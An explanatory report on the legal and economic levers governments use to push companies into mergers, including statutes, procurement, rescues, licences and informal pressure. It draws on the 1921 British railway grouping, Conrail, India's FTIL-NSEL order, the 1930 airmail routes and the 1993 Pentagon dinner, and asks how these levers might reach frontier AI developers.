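# How governments compel companies to merge, and which of their levers reach frontier AI developers

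## What does it mean for a government to compel a merger?

A merger is any transaction that puts two previously independent companies under one owner. Companies usually merge because their owners and managers expect to benefit, but sometimes a government wants the merger more than the companies do. It may prefer one strong arms maker to two weak ones, or a sound bank to a failing one. Governments rarely order such mergers outright. More often, officials penalise refusal by withholding contracts, loans, licences or approvals, or they remove legal obstacles and press the directors to agree. The same methods could in principle be used on frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, if the US government came to prefer one large developer to several competing ones.

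### Who normally decides

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Code, in *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, sets out the ordinary procedure for a merger. Each company's board must adopt a resolution that approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. Shareholders then get at least 20 days' notice of a vote, and the agreement passes if the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock vote for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

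Shareholders matter less than this suggests. Those of the surviving company do not need to vote if its charter and existing shares stay as they are and it issues new shares worth no more than 20% of the old ones. The merger agreement may also let the directors, who act first, call off the deal after the shareholders have approved it. A government that wants a merger therefore has a small group of directors to win over. Under another section of the Delaware Code, a board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. On a nine-member board with five directors present, three votes can be enough, unless the company's own rules require more.

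Creditors are involved when the deal rearranges a company's debts. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 (*Court sanction for compromise or arrangement*) requires approval by a majority in number of the creditors or shareholders who vote, holding 75% of the value, and then by a court. Competition authorities have a say too. In the US, the parties to certain deals above $133.9 million must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before they close (Faegre Drinker, 2026). That threshold took effect on 17 February 2026 (JD Supra, *FTC Announces HSR Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026 Transactions*).

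An acquisition can take three legal forms, and the form determines whose consent the buyer needs. In a share purchase, the buyer acquires the target's shares from their owners, and with them the power to replace the board. The directors don't have to agree. If the board is hostile, the buyer can bid to the shareholders directly or, as Open Casebook's *Types of M&A Transactions* (2024) describes, run a proxy contest, a campaign to have shareholders vote in new directors. The drawback is that shareholders who won't sell keep their shares.

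In an asset sale, the company sells its property, and the buyer can choose which assets and liabilities to take. Chambers' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026) treats this choice as central to the negotiation. The purchased assets may not amount to a business. In Open Casebook's example, someone who buys an outdoor gear shop's land, building and stock still has no working shop, because suppliers and employees don't transfer as assets.

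A statutory merger, which Indian law calls an amalgamation, turns two companies into one by operation of law. All assets and liabilities pass to the survivor, as Baker McKenzie's *Common deal structures* explains. A majority of shareholders can typically bind the rest, but both boards have to consent. This form is best suited to compulsion in the strict sense because the law itself transfers the property, so a legislature that can write a merger statute can also leave out the requirement that the boards consent.

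### Blocking, permitting and compelling

A government does not compel a merger by blocking or permitting one. Blocking, which competition authorities do, keeps the companies separate, and permitting still leaves them free not to combine. *Paving the way for job losses* (MacFarlane, 2026) reports that Democrats on the US Senate Banking Committee counted 30 mergers worth over $10 billion in 2025 and accused the Justice Department of "minimal review". The accusation is partisan, but even if it is entirely right, approving a merger with little review does not force the companies to go through with it.

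A government compels a merger when a company that would rather stay independent ends up merged because of something the government did or threatened to do. Blocking some mergers can amount to compelling another. If a company needs a buyer to survive and the government rejects every buyer but one, the government has chosen the owner without issuing an order.

Governments have eight main levers, meaning powers or resources that can change what a board decides:

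- A legislature can merge named companies by statute, or let ministers do it by order, and either way the result is a compulsory amalgamation.
- A government that buys a company's products has procurement leverage, and can make future orders depend on a merger.
- A government that lends to a company, guarantees its debts or rescues it can attach a merger to the money.
- Ministries that issue operating licences and export permissions can withhold them from a company that stays independent.
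- Investment screening, the review of acquisitions on national security grounds, lets officials refuse one buyer and accept another.
- A state that owns shares can vote them for a merger, and a golden share, which carries a veto over named corporate decisions whatever the size of the holding, lets it obstruct the alternatives.
- An antitrust waiver lets a merger proceed although competition rules would normally block or delay it.
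- Ministers can also simply call the directors in and tell them what the government would like.

### Four degrees of coercion

These levers differ in practice in how much choice they leave the board. The board cannot legally refuse an order. If it resists a threat, the company loses its main income or fails. If it declines an inducement, the company forgoes a benefit. With a permission, the state only removes an obstacle to the merger.

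India has one of the clearest powers to order a merger. Section 237 of its Companies Act, 2013 lets the central government amalgamate two or more companies once it is satisfied that this is "essential in the public interest". The section requires no board resolution or shareholder vote. The companies must receive a draft of the order and have at least two months to object. Shareholders and creditors whose rights are reduced are entitled to compensation, and the amount can be appealed to a tribunal. Such orders are rare. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court rationale for setting aside FTIL-NSEL merger* mentions a belief that the government had never used the 1956 version of the power on two non-government companies before it ordered the FTIL-NSEL merger. The Supreme Court struck down that order in a judgment by Nariman (2019), *63 Moons Technologies Ltd. v. Union of India*.

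Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, in which the victim need do nothing, from volitional coercion, in which a threat brings the victim to perform the act. An amalgamation order resembles physical coercion. A threat gets the board members to hold the meeting, pass the resolution and sign, so on paper the result looks just like a merger they wanted.

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than some baseline, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, pointed out that the baseline could be either what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. Suppose a shipyard has depended on navy orders for thirty years, and the navy announces that only a merged yard will get the next one. If the baseline is what normally happens, this is a threat, because the shipyard will lose its usual business unless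 it merges. But if the baseline is what the shipyard is entitled to, the navy is only declining to make an offer, since it doesn't owe the shipyard an order.

The normal course of events seems the better baseline for judging pressure on a board, because directors plan around the income they expect rather than the income they deserve. If the navy provides most of the shipyard's income, the shipyard is under threat. If the navy provides only a twentieth, the lost order counts as an inducement, because the board can weigh the loss and choose whether to accept it.

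Some offers leave the recipient as little choice as a threat does, and Kiener describes a dispute over when they are coercive. Feinberg held that an offer coerces when the recipient "has no choice" but to accept or suffer something unacceptable, whoever caused the trouble. Zimmerman also required that the person making the offer had kept the recipient out of a better position. If a government offers a rescue loan to a bank days from collapse, on condition that it merges, the loan is coercive on Feinberg's account. On Zimmerman's, it is coercive only if the government had also blocked the bank's other ways of avoiding collapse. On the four degrees, the offer counts as a threat because the bank would collapse if it refused.

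The same difficulty arises in American free-speech law. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had allegedly offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated infractions if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court held that the insurer could reasonably understand this as coercion, "whether seen as a threat or as an inducement". The ruling protects speech, so it applies to mergers only by analogy, but it is a reason not to rely on how officials label a proposal.

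### The board's choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes coercion as both a technique that one party uses and a reason for which the other party acts. The degrees of coercion describe the technique, and a rough estimate is enough to describe the reason.

Let S be the value of the company if it stays alone and the government leaves it in peace. Let M be what its owners' stake is worth after merging, and B any sweetener the government adds. Let L be the loss if the government carries out its threat, and p the chance, in the board's judgement, that it will. Merging brings M + B. Refusing brings S with probability 1 − p and S − L with probability p, which averages out at S − pL. The board yields when

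M + B > S − pL

Suppose S = 100, M = 80, B = 5 and L = 60. Merging is worth 85, and refusing is worth 100 − 60p, which is less than 85 when p is above 0.25. So the directors will merge if they think there is more than a one in four chance that the government means its threat, even though the company would have been worth 15 more on its own.

If L = 2 and the other values stay the same, refusing is worth 98 to the board even when it is certain that the government will act. Merging is worth 85, so the board never agrees to merge.

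Rearranging the inequality shows that the board gives way when p exceeds (S − M − B) / L. The numerator, here 15, is what the owners sacrifice by merging. If L is smaller than this sacrifice, the threat cannot work however credible it is. Above that size, the larger L is, the less credible the threat needs to be. The sweetener reduces the sacrifice. Without the sweetener of 5, the board in the first example would hold out until p reached a third, and a sweetener of more than 20 would make the threat unnecessary.

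Each degree of coercion changes a different part of the calculation. An order removes the right-hand side, because the companies can no longer refuse. A threat changes L and p, and an inducement changes B. A permission only makes M available, so the companies merge only if M was already worth more than S.

US courts have considered how big L must be before pressure becomes compulsion in cases about federal money for the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a state stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget, and the Supreme Court called this "relatively mild encouragement". In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the figure was at least 10%, and Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head". SCOTUSblog compares the two figures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* notes that Roberts declined to say where between them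 pressure becomes compulsion. The rule rests on the Tenth Amendment, which protects states and not companies.

A fixed percentage is probably the wrong thing to look for with companies, because the threshold depends on how much a company sacrifices by merging. The board in the example sacrifices 15, so a threatened loss of 10 would not move it. A company that sacrifices only 3 would give in to the same threat once p passed 0.3.

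The calculation assumes that the board acts as one and cares only about the owners' money. Directors also have careers and reputations to protect, and sometimes face legal risk themselves. A director who fears prosecution may give in even when p is well below the threshold, while one who expects shareholders to sue over a low sale price may hold out even when p is above it. Companies also deal with the state repeatedly. Giving in teaches officials that threats work, but refusing may lose the company contracts or licences that nobody has mentioned yet, so the true L can be larger than the stated one.

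A government that relies on a company's products also harms itself by cutting the company off, and directors who know this will set p low. S can fall while the board deliberates, before the government has carried anything out. Nariman found that shares in 63 Moons dropped after the draft merger order appeared. The partner's board must also conclude that merging is its better option, and the government may have to pressure or pay that company as well.

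### Four tests for any case

Nobody outside the company's board can see p, and estimates of L tend to come from people who want it to look large or small. Four simpler questions are easier to answer from the public record, and they allow very different episodes to be compared.

A government can push companies to merge with or without naming the partner. A ministry that cuts three programmes to one gives its suppliers a reason to combine but lets them choose their partners. If the government names the partner, the company loses that choice too, along with much of its bargaining power over the price, because no rival bidder can appear.

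A useful measure of compulsion is how much the company stood to lose by refusing to merge, relative to its income or its chance of survival. The minister's tone is a poor substitute.

A formal order gives a company something to challenge in court, so the harshest degree of coercion can also be the easiest to contest. If an official lets a contract lapse or only makes a telephone call, there may be nothing for a judge to annul.

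According to Kiener, most theorists treat "coerce" as a success verb, so a target who holds out was never coerced. That usage would exclude the most useful cases for measuring a lever, because a refusal shows what the government did when a company defied it and whether the company survived. Cases where the company gave in are harder to interpret, since its board may have wanted the merger anyway and used the government as an excuse. The known refusals are also a biased sample. A company that refuses in private and hears nothing more leaves no public record, so the known cases probably make governments look more effective than they are.

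## Can a legislature order companies to merge?

A legislature can order companies to merge. In 1921 the British Parliament combined most of the country's roughly 120 railway companies into four, and none of the companies listed in the law could choose to stay independent. Similar attempts in the United States and India ran into more trouble, largely because judges there can ask whether the owners were paid fairly.

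### How Parliament grouped the railways

Private companies had built Britain's railways, often laying parallel lines that competed for the same traffic. The government took control of the network during the First World War and kept it until 15 August 1921, while shareholders retained ownership. Eric Geddes, the minister of transport and a former North Eastern Railway executive, thought the pre-war competition wasteful. But he opposed nationalisation because he expected it to bring poor management and a corrupting closeness between railways and politicians. In a Cabinet paper of 9 March 1920, he proposed privately owned regional monopolies: five in England, one more for London's passengers, and one each for Scotland and Ireland.

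The eventual bill passed its third reading in the Commons by 237 votes to 62 and became law on 19 August 1921, four days after state control ended. A schedule to the *Railways Act 1921* (1921) lists the companies by name in four groups. The main companies in each group had to amalgamate, and the new company then absorbed the smaller ones. The North Western, Midland and West Scottish group, for example, had eight main companies, including the Midland Railway and the Caledonian Railway. A company that disliked its group had few alternatives, because it needed the minister's consent to pool receipts or share traffic with a railway in another group.

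Parliament first let the companies set the terms. They had until 1 January 1923, a little over 16 months, to submit a scheme that every main company in the group had accepted. The scheme set out what securities in the new company each old shareholder would receive. Before submitting it, the companies had to put it to their shareholders and debenture holders (long-term lenders). It then went to the Railways Amalgamation Tribunal, three commissioners named in the Act. The tribunal had to confirm an agreed scheme unless the companies had broken the Act's rules. If a group missed the deadline, the tribunal wrote the scheme itself.

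Either way, the scheme bound everyone "as if enacted in this Act". If the tribunal postponed a group's start beyond 1 July 1923, it could order the companies to run as one undertaking in the meantime and share the net receipts. Most of the mergers took effect at the start of 1923, though some companies had combined during 1922 and a few took some months longer.

So the companies could negotiate only the terms. Each could compare the stake its partners offered with the stake it expected from the tribunal. A company that expected the tribunal to award it 20% of the new stock would accept an offer of 21% and refuse one of 18%. If its partners expected roughly the same award, they had good reason to settle.

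The Act made the award easier to predict. The tribunal had to consider all the circumstances, particularly each company's value based on its net revenue, both alone and as part of the group. But it had to ignore any extra value that came solely from the compulsory merger. Suppose a line earned £100,000 a year by itself, and the merger would add £30,000 by sending more traffic over it. The owners could demand part of that £30,000 in a voluntary deal, but the tribunal could not award them any of it. This matters a lot when eight companies have to agree, because otherwise each would have a reason to hold out until the others had signed.

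### What the railway companies got in return

Shareholders exchanged their old stock for securities in the new company rather than cash, and their old company was usually wound up. In the Western group, however, the Great Western Railway survived and issued new stock to the owners of the other six main companies. The state bought nothing, and what shareholders finally received depended on how well the merged railway did.

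The companies could not stop the bill, but they changed it. A 1920 government white paper had suggested six or seven regional companies with workers' representatives on their boards. The Railway Companies' Association opposed worker-directors, the Labour Party supported them, and the final Act provided agreed negotiating machinery instead. The old companies' shareholders elected the first boards. The second schedule, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Railways Act, 1921* (1921), allowed up to 28 directors in each of the two groups that reached into Scotland, which left seats for many of the old directors. Directors who lost their posts could receive compensation from their company's assets if the shareholders agreed.

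The companies had mixed success in changing how they were grouped. The government's 1921 white paper proposed two separate groups for Scotland, but the Scottish companies wanted to join the English groups and were allowed to. The association asked for five groups and got four. One small Welsh line, the Festiniog Railway, stayed out of the groups altogether. According to Festipedia's *Act of Parliament 1921*, it was due to join the Great Western until Lord Clwyd moved in August 1921 to take it out of the bill.

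The *Railways Act 1921* also settled the companies' claims for the government's wartime use of their lines. The Treasury paid £60 million in two equal instalments, due at the end of 1921 and the end of 1922, and in exchange the companies lost nearly all other claims arising from state control. It is hard to tell whether this was generous, since nobody ever tested the full claims. A company got its share even if it left everything to the tribunal, so the payment may have reduced opposition to the bill, but it did not reward companies for agreeing to a scheme.

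Britain had no constitutional minimum for what shareholders had to receive. The tribunal had to hear objectors it considered entitled to appear, and the appeal courts could settle points of law. But no British court could annul the Act itself, so the shareholders had only the protections they got written into it before it passed.

### American railways in 1920 and 1973

The United States tried to consolidate its railways at about the same time. The federal government had run them during the war and returned them to their owners in March 1920. In the Transportation Act of 1920, Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, to draw up a plan for combining them into a limited number of systems. The commission could approve mergers that fitted the plan, but it could not order one.

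The Interstate Commerce Commission published its final plan in 1929, and Congress relieved it of the task in 1940, when the planned systems had still not been formed. Strong railways had little reason to take on weak neighbours and faced no penalty if they declined. Of the four degrees of coercion, this was permission, though it came with a plan for which railways should combine. Geddes's companies also disliked parts of his plan, but if they did not agree terms by a deadline, somebody else would set them.

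Congress compelled a merger half a century later, after eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest had gone bankrupt. The largest was Penn Central, which lost $851 million between June 1970 and the end of 1973. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 set up a government corporation, the United States Railway Association, to decide which lines were worth keeping. Those lines would go to a new for-profit company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail. The merger worked by asset transfer. Conrail got the track and trains, and the bankrupt estates got Conrail securities plus up to $500 million in federally guaranteed debt.

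According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), each railroad's bankruptcy court could first keep the railroad out of the scheme by finding that it could be reorganised profitably under ordinary bankruptcy law and that this would serve the public better. The courts handling the Erie Lackawanna and the Boston & Maine found that their railroads could recover on their own. A court could also find the process unfair to the railroad's estate. Several did, including Penn Central's, but a special court of three federal judges reversed them, and the Act allowed no further appeal.

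The association then had to produce its plan, which would take effect unless either house of Congress rejected it within 60 days. Once Conrail's securities were deposited, the special court had ten days to order the bankruptcy trustees to hand over the property. The court would decide whether the payment was fair only after the transfer. Justice Brennan wrote in the majority opinion that the Rail Act "empowers no court, including this Court, to prevent" the transfer.

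Penn Central's creditors objected that this took their property without the just compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. They complained that the railroad had to keep running at a loss while the planners worked, which reduced the assets securing their loans, and that they would receive shares of doubtful value at the end. A lower court agreed with them about the operating losses and blocked part of the scheme.

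The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It relied on the Tucker Act, an older law that lets people sue the federal government for money the Constitution entitles them to. Congress had not withdrawn that right, so the creditors could claim cash for any shortfall, with interest from the date of the taking. If the property was worth $3 billion by the constitutional standard and the securities only $1 billion, the Treasury would owe the other $2 billion.

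That made the scheme lawful but potentially very expensive. Congress had offered limited help and, as the court acknowledged, wanted to pay no more than the Constitution required. It ended up guaranteeing the whole price without knowing how much that would be. Justice Douglas, who in dissent called the law "a lawless maneuver of gigantic proportions", cited a study for Penn Central's trustees that valued its assets at about $13.6 billion in continued railway use and $3.5 billion if sold off for other purposes. The creditors could expect at most $500 million in guaranteed debt, and the rest would be stock in a company he saw no reason to expect to make money.

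Douglas's doubts about the stock were reasonable. The majority did not really answer them, but made them matter less by holding that the owners could sue the government for any shortfall if the stock was worth too little. Brennan took the same approach in 1990 to a law that turned disused railway land into trails. He did not decide whether the law took anyone's property, because the owners could sue for compensation if it did. Conrail began running trains in April 1976, and the argument over what the government owed for Penn Central's property lasted into the 1980s.

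Congress's power over two healthy companies is less clear. The majority upheld the law as an exercise of the bankruptcy power, under which a court can make creditors accept new securities for their old claims. It also noted that the complainants did not want to keep the railroad and mostly wanted to sell it sooner. Owners of a profitable company who want to stay independent are in a very different position, so Congress would probably have to treat the merger as a taking for public use and pay the full value. The court thought it "extremely questionable" whether all of that would have to be in cash, but did not decide.

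A statute that named two particular companies would also be open to challenge as a bill of attainder, a punishment imposed by a legislature without trial, which the Constitution forbids. The challenge would succeed only if a court found the law punitive, and a law that properly compensated the owners would be easier to defend.

### India's merger by ministerial order

Passing a new law for every merger is slow, so some legislatures give ministers a standing power to order mergers. Section 396 of India's Companies Act 1956, the forerunner of section 237, granted such a power, and the FTIL-NSEL case is its best-known test.

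National Spot Exchange Ltd. (NSEL) ran an electronic market for commodities. When it stopped trading in July 2013, about 13,000 traders said that 24 other members who had defaulted owed them about 56 billion rupees. An audit found that many of the trades were really loans and that much of the commodity stock meant to back them was missing. NSEL had almost no money. Its parent, Financial Technologies (India) Ltd. (FTIL), later renamed 63 Moons, owned 99.99% of it and had a net worth of about 28 billion rupees.

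In August 2014 the commodities regulator suggested merging NSEL with its parent, FTIL, so that FTIL's staff and money could help recover the debts. The government issued a draft order that October and a final one in February 2016. The order removed the legal separation that had protected FTIL from NSEL's debts. It did not bring independent companies under one owner, because FTIL already owned NSEL, but the case is still useful because the government's power and its limits would have been the same for two rivals.

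The Bombay High Court upheld the order in a 222-page judgment in December 2017, according to IndiaCorpLaw's *A Curious Case of ‘Public Interest’ in Indian Corporate Law* (2018). The Supreme Court overturned that decision in April 2019. Nariman, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, first distinguished a law from an order. India's constitution protects laws that merge companies in the public interest from challenge under its guarantees of equality and of certain freedoms, including the freedom to do business. The government argued that its order was a kind of legislation and shared this protection. Nariman disagreed because an order about two named companies applies a general rule to one case, which makes it an administrative act that has to respect those guarantees. The government would have had a much stronger case if India's parliament had merged the companies itself.

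Section 396 set the same public-interest test as section 237, and Nariman read the word "essential" in it as a separate condition. The regulator had described an emergency in 2014, but Nariman concluded that it had passed by the time of the final order, because the authorities had attached defaulters' assets worth about 54 billion rupees and the recovery was going ahead without a merger. That seems a little generous, since attaching assets does not itself pay the traders, who had received only about a tenth of what they were owed. But his conclusion does show the danger of a slow order, because the facts changed during the 16 months the government took to move from draft to final version.

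The government gave the court three public-interest reasons for the merger: restoring confidence in commodity exchanges, reflecting the fact that the two companies were practically one business, and helping to recover the debts. Nariman refused to consider the first two because they were missing from the draft order, so the companies had never had a chance to answer them. He treated the debts as the private concern of a group of traders. In his view, a compulsory merger had to benefit the community more widely, for instance by combining resources in a way that affected production or employment.

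The distinction between public and private interests is less clear than this suggests. The collapse of an exchange with 13,000 unpaid users could well deter other people from using exchanges, and the Bombay judges had accepted that argument. A legislature can also settle the matter in the wording of the law. India's banking law lists the interests of depositors as a separate ground for a compulsory merger, and the Supreme Court had earlier upheld the merger of a failing bank, Ganesh Bank, into a stronger one, Federal Bank, under that law. It also helped that Federal Bank had volunteered.

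The compensation question was more technical, but it may matter more for other companies. As under section 237, shareholders whose rights were reduced were owed compensation, but the official who assessed it awarded it to only one shareholder of NSEL and to none of FTIL's. The government argued, and the High Court accepted, that FTIL's shareholders had lost nothing because they would hold the same number of shares as before.

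Nariman held that shareholders care about what their shares are worth. FTIL had paid regular dividends, while NSEL had never paid one. After the merger, FTIL's shareholders would also be exposed to claims of up to 56 billion rupees, twice FTIL's net worth. When the final order came out, the share price fell from 89.90 rupees to 73.10 in just over two weeks, nearly a fifth. The government therefore had to assess these shareholders' loss before it made the order. According to a headnote from the Supreme Court of India, shareholders can go straight to judicial review when an official fails to make that assessment.

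Even after a proper assessment, any compensation for FTIL's shareholders would have come at their own expense or their creditors', because section 396 makes the merged company pay and the shareholders would have owned practically all of it. Payment by the merged company can compensate one company's shareholders when the other company gains at their expense. Making good a loss that all the owners share requires outside money, which in the American case came from the Treasury.

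The government still got part of what it wanted. The regulator had favored the merger partly to fund NSEL's efforts to recover the debts. FTIL promised the court that it would keep funding those efforts, and the judges held it to the promise.

### What a statute can do, and its price

A statute is the only lever that can force a merger without the board's signature or a shareholder vote. It can bind creditors who object and forbid the companies to combine with anyone else. The Rail Act also required the transfer to happen before the valuation, so that a dispute about money could not interrupt train service.

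Statutes suit some industries better than others. Most of a railway's value is in its track and stations, which can't be moved, so Parliament could safely give the companies 16 months to negotiate.

The most obvious drawback of legislation is that it takes time. Almost 34 months passed between Geddes's Cabinet paper and the main amalgamations. Conrail took 27 months from the date the Rail Act came into force, even though the railroads were bankrupt and the government had good reason to hurry. Companies can lobby during the delay, and some of the concessions they win will be permanent. The worker-directors, for example, never joined the railway boards. Emergency powers can shorten the wait. In 2023 the Swiss government used an ordinance to remove the shareholder votes on UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse.

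How much a government must pay to force a merger depends mostly on its constitution. Parliament could pay railway shareholders in new stock and leave them with the risk, whereas Congress could pay in stock only if the Treasury was liable for any shortfall. A standing power like section 396 looks cheaper and quicker because it needs no new law or public money, but using it on FTIL and NSEL led to more than four years of litigation, and the two companies were still separate at the end.

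## How does a government use its contracts to push suppliers together?

A government that cannot order two companies to merge may still be their main customer, and can decide what it buys, from whom and at what price. US officials have used that position at least twice to reduce the number of their suppliers. In 1930 the postmaster general told two airlines that he wanted them to run a mail route together. In 1993 Pentagon leaders warned their contractors that there would not be enough work for all of them, and left them to find their own partners.

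### The airmail routes of 1930

Private airlines began taking over mail flights from the US Post Office in the mid-1920s, and few could have survived on passengers alone. Air & Space Forces Association's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008) quotes a historian's estimate that in 1926 an airline would have had to charge a 150-pound passenger $450 for a thousand-mile flight to earn as much as it did from the same weight of mail. Payment by weight was also open to abuse. One airline mailed large numbers of Christmas cards, which cost nine cents each to send and earned it 18.

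Walter Folger Brown, who became postmaster general in 1929, wanted a few large airlines that could eventually support themselves by carrying passengers. *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011) explains that Brown worried open bidding would favour newcomers with cheap planes over established airlines, which had already paid for safety equipment and trained pilots.

The McNary-Watres Act of April 1930, which Brown largely wrote, changed the basis of payment from weight to space. An airline could earn up to $1.25 a mile for providing at least 25 cubic feet of cargo room, even if the plane flew empty. It earned more for radios, extra engines and night flying. Passenger capacity added 1.5 cents a mile for a plane with room for two to five people, rising to 7.5 cents for more than 30. These rates favoured companies that could afford big aircraft.

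The eligibility rules helped the same companies. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail and the Growth of the Airlines*, a new route had to go to the lowest responsible bidder that had flown a daily service of at least 250 miles for six months. An airline that had carried mail for two years could exchange its contract for a longer-lasting route certificate. Brown had also wanted to award contracts without bidding. Congress removed the clause that would have allowed this but let him extend or consolidate existing routes in the public interest, so he could still give an airline new territory without an auction.

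Brown called executives from the main airlines to his office on 19 May 1930. He showed them a map of the routes he wanted and asked them to agree on who should fly each one. He hoped they would arrange mergers among themselves until each route had a single operator. *Air Mail Contract Cancellations of 1934 and Resulting Litigation* (Godehn and Quindry, 1954) gives the fullest account of these events. Godehn and Quindry were lawyers for United Air Lines, but they drew on findings that both sides of a later court case largely accepted.

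The airlines were receptive. Jack Maddux of Transcontinental Air Transport (TAT) said that passenger airlines without a mail contract "could not live". Harris Hanshue, president of Western Air Express, offered to do "anything within reason" to avoid competitive bidding. Reporters later called these meetings the Spoils Conferences. The Post Office issued a press release about them, but small airlines that Brown had not invited had no part in dividing up the routes.

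By 4 June the airlines had agreed on seven of the twelve routes, most of them short. They could not settle the two new transcontinental ones, so they asked Brown to arbitrate and promised to accept his decision. He wanted TAT and Western Air Express to pool their resources and run the central route between New York and Los Angeles.

Brown still had to hold an auction, but his advertisement in August required six months' experience of scheduled night flying, which many small airlines lacked. TAT and Western Air Express bid jointly at 97% of the maximum rate. A rival group, United Avigation, offered to fly the route for 64%. Brown rejected that bid, partly because the group lacked the night experience, and so agreed to pay about 50% more than the lowest offer. On the southern transcontinental route, the only bidders were companies linked to the Aviation Corporation, which Brown had favoured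 for that route, and they asked for the maximum rate.

### How much choice did Western Air Express have?

Western Air Express earned about 66% of its revenue from mail in 1930. That May, a new route certificate cut its pay per mile between Los Angeles and Salt Lake City by more than half. The company lost about $200,000 that year. In its annual report, it blamed the lower pay and the need to keep flying all its routes for months to protect its claim to possible mail contracts (Western Air Express, 1931).

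The company then reorganised, in its own words, "to conform with the Postmaster General's program". It arranged to give up its interests on the southern route and put its lines from Los Angeles to San Francisco and Kansas City into a new company, Transcontinental & Western Air (TWA). In return it got about 48% of TWA, and Hanshue became TWA's first president. The company expected the deal to strain its finances, so it brought in a General Motors subsidiary as a shareholder. It also cut its payroll by two-thirds, according to the Delta Flight Museum.

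This was a merger of routes more than of whole companies. Western Air Express still owned two profitable mail lines outside TWA, which would probably have kept it in business if it had refused to merge. But it already flew passengers between Los Angeles and Kansas City, and a competitor with a mail contract could have flown the same route with the government covering much of the cost. For the part of the business that went into TWA, Brown's offer of a new contract was therefore closer to a threat than an inducement.

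TAT had its own reasons to agree. One of its executives, Daniel Sheaffer, told a Senate committee that Brown had promised it a transcontinental contract if it merged with Western Air Express. Time's *10-F to Honolulu* reports that he gave this testimony and amended it after lunch. Another witness complained that Brown had forced a sale to American Airways, the Aviation Corporation's airline, but the witness made a profit of $500,000 on it.

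Brown's influence extended beyond mergers. In 1931 he asked Boeing Air Transport, one of the companies in the United group, to extend its service 259 miles from Omaha to Watertown, South Dakota. The company expected the line to be unprofitable but agreed to run it. The airlines knew that a postmaster general who could revise their rates had plenty of ways to reward cooperation later.

### The backlash

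After the Democrats won the White House and both houses of Congress in 1932, the small airlines found a more sympathetic audience. A Senate committee under Hugo Black of Alabama spent months investigating the mail contracts. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had chaired the airlines' meetings in 1930, refused to hand over documents and let others remove some from his office. The Senate had him jailed for ten days (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Special Committee to Investigate Air Mail and Ocean Mail Contracts*).

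On 9 February 1934 James Farley, Brown's successor, cancelled every domestic airmail contract with ten days' notice and without a hearing. He relied on an 1872 law against combinations that prevented others from bidding for mail contracts. Offenders could lose their existing contracts and could not get new ones for five years.

The Army took over the flights with pilots who had little experience at night or in bad weather. The operation had 66 crashes and 12 deaths, and completed only about two-thirds of its scheduled flights. By early May Farley was awarding contracts to airlines again. The old contractors could not bid, but most came back after changing little more than their names, as American Airways did when it became American Airlines.

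Farley's rules also excluded any bidder with an officer or director who had joined the alleged combination. Before United Air Lines could bid, three of its directors, including its president, Philip G. Johnson, had to resign because they had attended meetings that the previous postmaster general had called.

Four years after using mail contracts to combine airlines, the U.S. government began using them to keep airlines apart. The Air Mail Act of June 1934 (U.S. Congress, 1934) made it unlawful for mail contractors on competing parallel routes to merge or come under common control. Contractors could hold no more than three mail contracts and could not own shares in aircraft manufacturers or other airlines. They also became ineligible if they paid any officer, director or regular employee more than $17,500 a year.

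United's companies sued for about $2.8 million. In 1941 the Court of Claims commissioner who heard the evidence cleared everyone of fraud, but the court rejected that view in December 1942. It found that the airlines had agreed with Brown not to bid for routes unless he had selected them, and it refused any damages for the cancellation. The companies received only the $364,423 they had already earned for carrying mail in early 1934. Some histories mistake the commissioner's view for the court's decision.

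One of the three judges disagreed about the agreement. United had the only transcontinental mail route in May 1930, so Brown's plan gave it new competitors and almost nothing in return. This objection is reasonable, and it suggests that United went along mainly to avoid offending Brown. That makes the result more worrying for a company in the same position, because going along with one administration's plan was no defence when the next administration decided the plan was illegal.

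### The dinner at the Pentagon

The Pentagon took a less direct approach after the Cold War. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 defence executives to dinner. Perry showed them a graph comparing the number of companies with the shrinking budget. He predicted that some would go out of business and said the rest should combine to reduce their overheads. Norman Augustine, a guest who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner the Last Supper. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025) notes that the Pentagon told the companies it would not direct the mergers itself.

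The Pentagon's first tool was the falling budget. Perry was partly giving a warning, because the cuts came more from Congress and the end of the Cold War than from anyone at the dinner. But the Pentagon could decide how to distribute the remaining orders. It could have kept more factories open by giving each a small share of the work, probably at a higher price per aircraft or missile. Perry told the companies not to expect that, which lowered the value of staying independent.

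The second instrument was money for restructuring. Standard terms barred a company that took over another's contracts from charging the government for extra costs the takeover caused. In July 1993 John Deutch, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed a memo that allowed such charges if the merger was likely to reduce the government's costs overall.

The rule mattered because many defence contracts are cost-plus, meaning the government pays the supplier's costs plus a fee. Suppose two missile makers merge and could close a factory for $100 million, mostly severance pay and moving expenses. Closing it would cut the cost of their contracts by $250 million over five years. Under cost-plus contracts the Pentagon gets those savings, so a company that had to pay the $100 million itself would have little reason to close the factory. If the Pentagon pays instead, it still saves a net $150 million.

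Critics called the policy "payoffs for layoffs". In 1997 Congress wrote a stricter test into permanent law. The Pentagon generally had to expect savings of at least twice what it paid, although it could accept a lower return if the merger preserved a critical capability.

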